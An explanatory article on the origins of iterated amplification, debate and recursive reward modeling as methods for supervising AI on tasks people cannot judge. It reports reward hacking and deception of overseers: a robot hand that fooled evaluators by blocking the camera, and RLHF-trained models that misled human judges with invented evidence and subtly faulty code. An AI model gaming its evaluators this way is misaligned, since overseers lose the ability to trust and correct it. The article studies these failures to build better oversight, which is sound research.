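# How iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling spread across OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

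## What problem were the three proposals meant to solve?

Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are three methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, published iterated amplification and debate in 2018. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory (now Google DeepMind), published recursive reward modeling the same year. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 and took up the same problem there.

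All three proposals address a weakness that is easiest to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning human judgements into a training signal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. This works when somebody can write the reward as a formula, as with the score in a video game. A task like scrambling an egg has no built-in score, and an agent given a slightly wrong formula may collect the reward without doing the job.

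### A shortage of human time

A person can supply the reward, but an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called this problem "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants a result that would please a user who spent a few hours looking it over. No user has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt has a reason to hide the mess under the rug.

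The remedy that Amodei and colleagues discussed at most length was an agent that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to infer the rest. As a simple first experiment, they suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward every time. This approach assumes that the human can reliably tell whether an office is clean by inspecting it, and lacks only the time to inspect it after every attempt.

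### How RLHF works

A year later OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which presented a method that went a long way towards solving the problem in that form. Of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), lists the sixth, Tom Brown, as an OpenAI researcher, but the conference version of the paper lists him under Google Brain.

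Their system runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, a game or a simulated robot body. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, so as to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls it a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare.
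3. A second neural network, the reward model, trains on all the comparisons so far. Its predictions are the reward that the agent pursues in the first process.

The agent never receives the game's score. Everything it learns about the goal comes from the reward model, which is trained only on human preferences.

The link between comparisons and rewards is a short formula. Write R(A) for the total reward that the model predicts over clip A, and R(B) for the total over clip B. The model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is then

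exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the totals are equal, the estimate is 50%. If A is ahead by one point, it is about 73%, and it rises towards 100% as the gap widens, much as a gap in chess ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until these estimates fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so no estimate exceeds 95%. They asked for comparisons rather than scores out of ten because people gave more consistent answers that way. They also trained several reward models at once and showed the human the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

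Training took little human work. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal on most of them, and in the driving game Enduro it beat a conventional agent because people gave it credit for merely making progress towards passing a car. On Qbert it never got past the first level with real human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

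The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot also went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, and staff who spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand for the same trick got a less elegant flip. The result is good evidence that a person can teach a goal nobody has written down. But the researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves, while contractors labelled most of the benchmark tasks, so it is weaker evidence that anyone could do this.

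People in these experiments judged roughly 0.1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. Human time, which had been scarce in 2016, was no longer the main obstacle, at least on tasks of this kind.

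When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had to extrapolate to situations that no person had judged, and the agent settled into behavior that the model overrated. Collecting feedback throughout training fixes this, provided that the person watching the rally can see that something is wrong.

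The same method later became the main way to carry out the final stage of training chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the adapted version, which starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. People compare pairs of its conversations, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well, often with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. By 2023, OpenAI had used this method on GPT-4, Anthropic on Claude, Google on Bard and Meta on Llama 2-Chat.

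### When people cannot tell good from bad

A reward model learns what people approve of, which matches what is good only when people can tell what is good. In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand instead placed itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth visible. This worked only because somebody noticed the trick and knew what a real grasp looks like. When evaluators can't recognize a trick, collecting more comparisons makes the problem worse, because each mistaken approval trains the reward model to score the trick highly, and the policy then learns to perform it.

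Language models can learn to persuade people that wrong answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two fairly small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People judged the output before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF they approved of the output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the share that was correct hardly changed. The share of wrong output they accepted as right rose from 41% to 65% on the reading task in one version of the experiment, and by 18 points in programming. Although neither model was trained to deceive, the question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty code that still passed the simple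 tests people tended to try.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in a hurry, but more time does not seem to solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They class this as a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning one that no improvement within the method will remove, and they class ordinary carelessness as a tractable problem.

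The 2018 papers anticipated this before there were chatbots to show it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a person can do the task herself, such as saying what is in a picture, and the machine can copy her. At the second, she cannot do the task but can recognise when it has been done, such as a backflip. At the third, she can neither do the task nor reliably judge the result, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle for her to find. RLHF had moved machine learning from the first level to the second but provided no method for the third.

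Much valuable work is hard for people to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network as examples. Waiting to see how a policy affects the economy could take years, and a training signal that slow is nearly useless. Rewarding something easier to measure would repeat the 2016 problem with higher stakes, since an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction may end up manipulating users into reporting it. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave further examples of outcomes that people might be unable to judge: machine code, folded proteins, the internal workings of a neural network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects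 come too late to guide training.

### The three proposals

The proposals share a starting point. If a person cannot judge the work alone, other AI systems might help her judge it.

**Iterated amplification** is mainly the idea of Paul Christiano, who was first author of both the 2017 preference paper and the 2018 amplification paper while at OpenAI. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has several copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results to answer the original question. A new model then learns to imitate the person and copies working together, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new, stronger model.

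**Debate** came from Geoffrey Irving, who was also at OpenAI then. He was still working on it at Google DeepMind when Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Two models answer a question and take turns arguing in short statements, then a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Because one model's win is the other's loss, each has an incentive to expose flaws that the judge would otherwise miss.

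**Recursive reward modeling** came from Jan Leike, who led the work at DeepMind. He later moved to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where he co-leads the Alignment Science team, according to the research training programme MATS. In this method, people first use ordinary reward modeling to train a model on a task simple enough for them to evaluate. That model then helps them evaluate a more capable model on a harder task, for instance by summarising a novel or checking the experiments in a research paper. Each new model can help evaluate the next.

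In all three proposals, a human still makes the final judgment about what counts as good, but what she has to look at differs. In iterated amplification she looks at a handful of sub-answers, in debate at one line of argument, and in recursive reward modeling at a long piece of work with an assistant's notes beside it.

### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

The three proposals are now grouped under "scalable oversight", a term Amodei and colleagues coined in 2016 for a different problem. They were concerned with a judge who was competent but had too little time, whereas the 2018 proposals addressed tasks that a person might not be able to judge competently even with unlimited time.

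The term "scalable oversight" changed meaning gradually. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) first presents it as learning from a few expert labels, then says that for a very intelligent system the issue is no longer one of data or human effort "but of safety", since people might be unable to tell whether the system was deceiving them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues still cite the 2016 paper for the idea, and they list debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling among the candidate techniques.

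By 2023, "scalable oversight" could mean the techniques themselves. Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, defined it in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast, as a portfolio of ideas that let people "leverage AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks". His typical examples began with debate, recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification. He described scalable oversight as a natural continuation of RLHF, which he did not expect to scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

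The two definitions of scalable oversight can confuse readers because they classify the preference paper differently. It is a success of scalable oversight by the 2016 definition, because it needed only a little human feedback, but only a starting point by Leike's, because no AI helped the people who compared the clips. The older sense was still in use in 2023, when Casper and colleagues explained the term as supervising models with limited resources and bandwidth. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traced the problem to both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate.

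Later definitions gave the human judge an even smaller role. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and their definition doesn't mention people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side and reports finding no literature on how people can keep supervising AI systems that produce a great deal of work, for example when models write the code and run the experiments in a research project. That is close to the question Amodei and colleagues asked about the cleaning robot.

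## How did iterated amplification begin at OpenAI?

Christiano began working out the main idea of iterated amplification on his blog in 2014, before he joined OpenAI. According to Filan (2021), he joined after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, and eventually ran the company's language model alignment team before leaving.

The 2014 posts describe an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate rather than pursuing a goal of his own. Christiano hoped that mistakes in such a system would be mild. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does a careless job, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the fact. But Arthur only does what looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits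 the quality of his decisions.

In December 2014 Christiano suggested raising that limit by letting Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. As Arthur learns, the two together judge better than Hugh could alone, and Arthur then learns from their better ratings. In the 2018 paper, the agent instead helps a person produce answers.

In a 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving recalled that when he joined OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing schemes that used language to break reasoning into parts. He also recalled that Christiano and Alec Radford, later the first author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, tried RLHF on language that summer without success. This is one person's memory nine years later, but the failure may help explain why OpenAI first tried iterated amplification, which was meant for questions in ordinary language, on shuffles and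 graphs.

### The loop, step by step

Iterated amplification is also called iterated distillation and amplification, after its two steps. In amplification, a person and several copies of the model answer a question together, and in distillation, a model learns to imitate that team.

In the 2018 paper Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model X. For question-answering, one round runs as follows:

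1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and continues up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. This completes the amplification.
4. X trains on many such pairs of questions and final answers until it can go from one to the other in a single step. This is the distillation.
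5. H starts again with copies of the improved X.

The gain comes from repetition. Suppose H always asks three subquestions. After one round, X imitates H working with three helpers. After two rounds, it imitates a team in which each of those helpers has three helpers of its own. After ten rounds, the tree of questions has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at the bottom, but H never handles more than three at a time. If all goes well, X approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

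Distillation does not preserve the tree of subanswers. The trained model doesn't have to solve a problem in the pieces that H used, and it may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. Losing the tree also means that nobody can check the finished model's answer by reading through its subanswers.

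Christiano set out his reasons for hoping that the result would stay aligned, meaning that it would go on trying to do what people want, in a comment under Vika (2018), *New safety research agenda*, a post announcing DeepMind's reward modeling paper. There are three conditions:

- Amplification preserves alignment, so that a team built from aligned copies is itself aligned.
- Distillation preserves alignment, provided that the expert doing the training is "smart enough" compared with the agent it trains.
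- Amplification produces experts that are smart enough for this.

The loop also needs either an aligned agent to start from or an amplification step that works from any starting point. Christiano liked the division because each half looked easier than the whole problem, though he expected one half to contain almost all the difficulty.

Some readers worried more about distillation, because a network can match the team's answers on every training question and still behave differently on new ones. In the discussion under Christiano's October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader called making this step safe the hardest challenge of the approach. The proposed remedies were adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the model misbehave), formal verification and tools for looking inside networks. The reader doubted that a model trained under such restrictions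 could keep up with one trained without them. Christiano's 2017 estimate, quoted in the same discussion, was that there was a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually using the basic strategy to train harmless agents that matched the state of the art.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, was more sceptical. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he objected that the scheme had too many free variables. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's reply would deal with part of it but seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky could see no one setting of the variables that made the whole scheme work. The objection had some force at the time, because nobody had fully specified the procedures for amplification and distillation.

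### An example with pineapples

Suppose somebody asks how many pineapples there are in Denmark at this moment. H has no idea, but she knows that the stock of a thing equals the rate at which people use it multiplied by the time it sits around. She puts three subquestions to copies of X. The answers here are illustrative inputs, not data:

- How many people live in Denmark? Six million.
- How many pineapples does each of them eat in a year? One.
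- How long does a pineapple spend in the country before somebody eats it? Fourteen days.

H then works out the answer:

6,000,000 × 1 × 14/365 ≈ 230,000 pineapples

This step is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, X is trained to answer the question directly with 230,000, and to answer many similar questions about other fruit and other countries the same way. In the next round, H can take on a larger question, such as the number of pineapples in the five Nordic countries, by asking X for each country's total and adding them up. Each total now takes one call to X, whereas the Danish total previously took three calls and some arithmetic.

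The example also shows how an error can spread. If one copy of X assumes the pineapples are tinned and estimates a storage time of one year, the total rises to six million. H will catch this only if the figure seems odd to her or she uses another subquestion to check it. Otherwise, distillation trains X to give the wrong total, and the error carries over into the Nordic estimate.

Most of the tasks Christiano had in mind involve values, unlike counting pineapples. Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. To combine the answers, she has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth and which risks are acceptable. These preferences are implicit in how she combines the answers, and X is supposed to learn them as it learns the task, without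 anyone writing them down as a formula.

All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from. Christiano and colleagues thought the assumption would probably hold, because human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of X would not have.

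### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano wrote the October 2018 paper with Dario Amodei and Buck Shlegeris, who did the work while at OpenAI. They tried the loop on five small algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The last column of the table shows how many times the system consulted this program.

| Task | What the model has to answer | How the program splits the question | Consultations |
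|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after as many as 63 repeats of one fixed shuffle of 64 items | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a connected group of points | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
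| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

The shuffle task shows the loop most clearly. At first X answers at random. The program can work out two or three repeats without calling X, by looking up where the shuffle sends an item, and X learns to copy those answers. The program can then handle four to seven repeats by calling X twice and sometimes adding one more look-up. As X learns each new range, the program can handle up to 15 repeats, then 31, then 63. Accuracy drops slightly at each level because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below.

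A second network kept the number of consultations with the program low. It learned to imitate how the program chose subquestions and combined answers, then generated X's training data in the program's place. If a real human did the program's job, the same method would save her time.

The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split and recombine a question, and it solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It used about twice as much computation per question. X still had to train on a huge number of answers, but the system generated them itself, whereas supervised learning needs somebody to supply them.

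The saving in data is less impressive than it looks because each decomposition was a short, regular procedure, much simpler than the task it helped solve. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, since imitating how a person splits questions might require a good language model. The program also received the correct answer whenever it queried a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an item.

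Every question in these experiments was a short string of symbols with a known method for solving it, and no person split the questions, so the experiments did not test natural language or human decomposition. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that using a real human would have introduced complications and that it planned to do so later.

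According to the same announcement, such a human must be able to break any piece of the task into smaller parts and do the smallest parts herself. For example, someone defending a computer network might consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. At the lowest level, she might decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The shuffle task meets both requirements by construction, but network security may not, since an attack can consist of steps that each look innocent.

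Christiano and colleagues also simplified the distillation step in their experiments by training X to imitate the team's answers. For many important applications, they expected to learn a reward function from the team's judgements instead and train X to maximise it. That would bring back a weakness of RLHF, because X could learn to exploit errors in the reward function, a problem to which imitation is less prone.

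### The parallel with AlphaGo Zero

Iterated amplification closely resembles Expert Iteration, a training method in which a slow search finds good moves in a game and a network learns to predict them. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, without studying human games. It has a network that suggests moves and another function that predicts who will win, and it uses both to guide a search of 1,600 steps. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano described this search as amplification, because it picks a better move than the network would unaided. The network then trains to predict the search's choice, which he described as distillation.

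In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of Go determine a winner even when both players are terrible, so the network keeps being corrected. Iterated amplification has no such outside result to correct a team whose members agree on a wrong answer. In the discussion under his post, Christiano conceded that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and he said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Those experiments showed that training can stabilize without an outside score, at least when every question comes with a sound decomposition.

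Christiano had described Hugh consulting Arthur almost three years before he wrote about AlphaGo Zero, so the program cannot have been the source of the idea. He thought it quite likely that future training methods would take this form even if nobody read his work. DeepMind's Go programs did give OpenAI's researchers confidence. Irving told Reed that AlphaGo had provided "emotional licence" to design alignment methods around explicit reasoning, because mixing such reasoning with learned intuition had produced the strongest Go player in the world.

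### Ought tests decomposition with people

Irving had objections to relying on human decomposition, and the OpenAI experiments had not settled the question. Ought, a non-profit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller with Christiano on its board, took it up. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the project with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its answer arrives at once. If each copy also has 100 assistants, there are 10,000 at the second level. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree could and could not solve.

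It called this way of organising thought factored cognition. Christiano distinguished this from amplification, because people can split up questions without training a model on the results.

Ought's design gave each participant a single question in an isolated workspace. They could answer it, take notes or pass subquestions to other participants, each of whom saw only their own part. Participants shared long documents as pointers, which the recipient could open piece by piece. The isolation meant that many people could work on a problem for a few minutes each only if they wrote down everything the others needed from them, and a model could learn to imitate what they wrote. One person working on the same problem for a week would leave much of their thinking unwritten.

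The hardest cases are those where people normally learn as they go. A student who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved dozens of easier ones and developed a feel for the subject. A group of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to replace that feel with written steps. Ought identified such problems as a demanding test, along with puzzles people tend to solve only after sleeping on them.

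Ought built several programs for recursive question-answering, ran a collaborative experiment on programming puzzles, and in January 2020 published a report on having people evaluate arguments about film reviews one step at a time. The early experiments were small. Stuhlmüller said that the participants already knew the research behind the experiments, and that Ought planned to run more and longer ones with paid contractors. People who know why they are splitting a question are probably better at it than contractors would be, so their success would have been limited evidence for the method.

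Failure would also have been hard to interpret, because the theory concerns trees of thousands of workspaces or more, which a small group cannot fill. A much larger tree might still solve a textbook problem that defeated 20 people. Ought considered ways around this, such as reusing earlier answers and automating the simpler steps, but machine learning in 2018 could not provide the general-purpose automation Ought needed. By September 2022, Ought was publishing a software library and a tutorial for splitting tasks among calls to language models.

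## How did debate grow out of amplification?

Geoffrey Irving came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification better, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI. Before he joined OpenAI in 2017, he had worked on using machine learning to prove theorems at Google Brain, which was then separate from DeepMind.

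Irving worried that amplification would be inefficient. If splitting every question into smaller ones took far more computing than answering it directly, developers would have a reason to choose less safe methods that needed less of it. He was also thinking about what to do when people could not understand a model's answers. Developers could train a second model to explain the answers, but people might not understand the explanations either, and would then need a third. For a long time this seemed to him like "ridiculous epicycles", with no clear end.

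AlphaGo changed Irving's view of both problems, because slow, explicit search during training had made it much stronger. (He probably meant AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, since the original AlphaGo was not trained this way.) He then realised that the extra models could look for flaws instead of explaining. If the second model finds flaws in the answer and the third finds flaws in the second's objections, they are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and machine learning was already very good at such games.

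Theoretical computer science also shaped the idea. Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that much of his work since joining OpenAI applies that field's knowledge of how to check a computation run by someone with more resources than you.

### The rules and the central claim

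In its simplest version, the game in the 2018 debate paper runs as follows:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They are free to give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing. That debater wins.

Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself. People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the first answer, because a well-trained debater opens with the answer it can best defend.

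The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. Each debater picks the point most likely to change the judge's mind instead of listing everything that matters about the two places. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway through, such as Hawaii, loses.

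Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test and expected its truth to vary with the setting. Even if it holds, training might not find the honest strategy. For example, two honest debaters could get out of practice at exposing lies, and one could then win for a while by going back to lying.

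### Why a weak judge might be enough

The paper's main theoretical argument is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much work different problems take. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that can do only a modest amount of work, meaning that the number of steps grows as some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What the system can answer depends on how the judge takes part:

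- **The judge answers alone.** This covers the problems in the class P, which a program can solve in polynomial time.
- **One model proposes an answer and the judge checks it.** This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. A large sudoku is a good example. RLHF works at this level.
- **Two models debate and the judge decides.** Each extra statement allows harder problems. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

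One of the paper's examples, counting primes, shows how little work the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100. The true number is 25, but the judge doesn't want to count them, so Alice must also say how many are below 50 and how many are above. She says 15 and 11. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 10, so he points to it. Alice then has to split her 11 between the numbers from 50 to 74 and those from 75 to 99, and Bob again points to a false count. After about seven rounds, she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses.

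The judge only added a few pairs of numbers and tested one number at the end. A debate over a trillion numbers would take about 40 rounds. If Alice had said 25 at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. Real models will not play perfectly, and people, unlike the program in the argument, make mistakes. The halving method is also clumsy for statistics. To settle the average height of everyone in the world, debaters would need about 33 rounds to get down to one person. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that it would be "super embarrassing" if an elaborate safety method could not answer a trivial statistical question quickly. His fix for averages was to have Alice state a figure, pick a person at random, and take points from Alice according to the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height, so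 that her best move is to state the true average. He had no such fix for intuition, such as a forecaster's feeling, after looking at years of weather, that it will rain tomorrow.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only four or six pixels of each image. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing those pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones. To make a 5 look like a 6, it might trace the curve at the bottom, while the honest player revealed pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

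The researchers trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. The table compares its accuracy on such pixels with the share of images on which the honest player won.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The test in the last column was fairly strict, because the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies to win an image. The gap between the last two columns shows how much it matters that a liar can't change which digit it claims. The most successful lies were 8 and 9, perhaps because players could reveal only pixels with ink. Showing an empty spot where an 8 has ink would help prove that a digit is not an 8.

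In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues explained the result by saying that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. This is a small-scale version of debate's central claim, and the experiment supports it for these images.

The experiment provides much less evidence about human judges. Its judge was a classifier, which has no preferred answer and can't be swayed by flattery, jargon or fatigue. The players had an advantage because they saw more of the image than the judge, not because they reasoned better, and a person who saw the same image could have named the digit at once. The players also weren't trained. Each chose its pixels by running 10,000 simulated continuations per move, with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether training would produce honest debaters.

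### One debate as one path through the tree

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 essay by Irving and Amanda Askell, calls debate "a modified version of iterated amplification". The question about pineapples in Denmark shows what the two methods have in common. Amplification breaks this question into a tree of subquestions about population, appetite and storage time, and requires an answer to every one.

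In a debate on the same question, Alice might claim that there are six million pineapples, and Bob might reply that she has assumed each one spends a year in storage. Alice must then defend that figure, and the rest of the debate is about how long shops and importers keep fruit. They don't discuss the population, because Bob thinks the mistake is elsewhere. The debate follows only one path down the tree, so even in a ten-layer tree with 59,049 questions at the bottom, it passes through only ten questions.

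The judge can assess the whole tree from one path because Bob wants to win. If any answer in the tree is false, a strong opponent will steer the debate towards it. If strong opponents keep looking and never find a false answer, the judge has good reason to trust the rest of the tree without reading it. Christiano had seen a similar use for debates in 2015. Training by amplification might never reach an error deep in the tree, but a debater could steer towards it.

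The main difference is that in debate the next question is chosen by an opponent who gains by exposing a mistake, rather than by a person or a model that imitates one, as in amplification. This can make debates much shorter. An amplification tree that compares two options at a time needs about ten layers to choose the best of 1,000 vacation destinations. A debate needs two statements, because if the first debater names anything but the best destination, the second can name a better one.

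This shortcut depends on how good the opponent is. Irving's example was a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world with exactly one. Alice says there are none and challenges Bob to point to one. If Bob can't find the swan, Alice wins with a false answer. In amplification, a person could in principle divide the world into regions and search each one, which would be slow but would not rely on Bob.

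### Can people split questions completely?

By 2019 Irving, Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought disagreed about how far to rely on people to break a question into subquestions. Irving objected that a person has to think of every subquestion that matters. He gave the example of people assessing a job applicant whose name sounds black. They don't want to be racist, but it doesn't occur to them that they could be. They split the decision into sensible questions about experience and education, and a little prejudice affects each answer. Asking whether the name is influencing them would expose the problem, but nobody thinks to ask. In a debate, the opponent could raise that question.

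Irving expected people to need a lot of training to split questions reliably, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he had little confidence it would work. By his account, Christiano and Stuhlmüller leaned towards having people reason about how to reason. A person asked where to go on vacation would first ask for a good way to decide. This helps in the hiring case, because someone who asks what mistakes people commonly make when they read applications may learn about the effect of names without suspecting herself of prejudice. But she may then need to ask how to find out about common mistakes, and Irving thought this could soon become "a mess". He preferred debate because the judge could stick to concrete claims about Bali and Alaska.

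Neither side had much evidence, since Ought's experiments with people were still small. The 2018 paper had also described a compromise, in which amplification trains the subquestion-asking model to expose errors in the answers instead of imitating a person's questions. That removes the human limit Irving worried about, but it makes amplification much more like debate and brings back the reliance on a strong opponent.

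### The case for social scientists

Debate requires less of people than amplification does, but they still need to judge well. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and a debater who is rewarded for convincing them may learn to exploit this. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI who later moved to Anthropic, argued that researchers could start studying the problem at once by using people as the debaters as well as the judge. They would then apply what they learned once language models were capable enough to replace the human debaters.

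They guessed that debate would amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who was willing to be corrected would become less biased, because an honest debater would point out the bias, while a judge who enjoyed having the bias confirmed would become more biased. There might be a threshold of judge ability above which debate works and below which it does harm. Askell had described this threshold in a 2018 talk in London, where she also said that training might need millions or tens of millions of short human judgements. The quality of ordinary judges would therefore matter a great deal.

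She and Irving hoped to find or train "superjudges". They took the idea from forecasting research, which had found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more.

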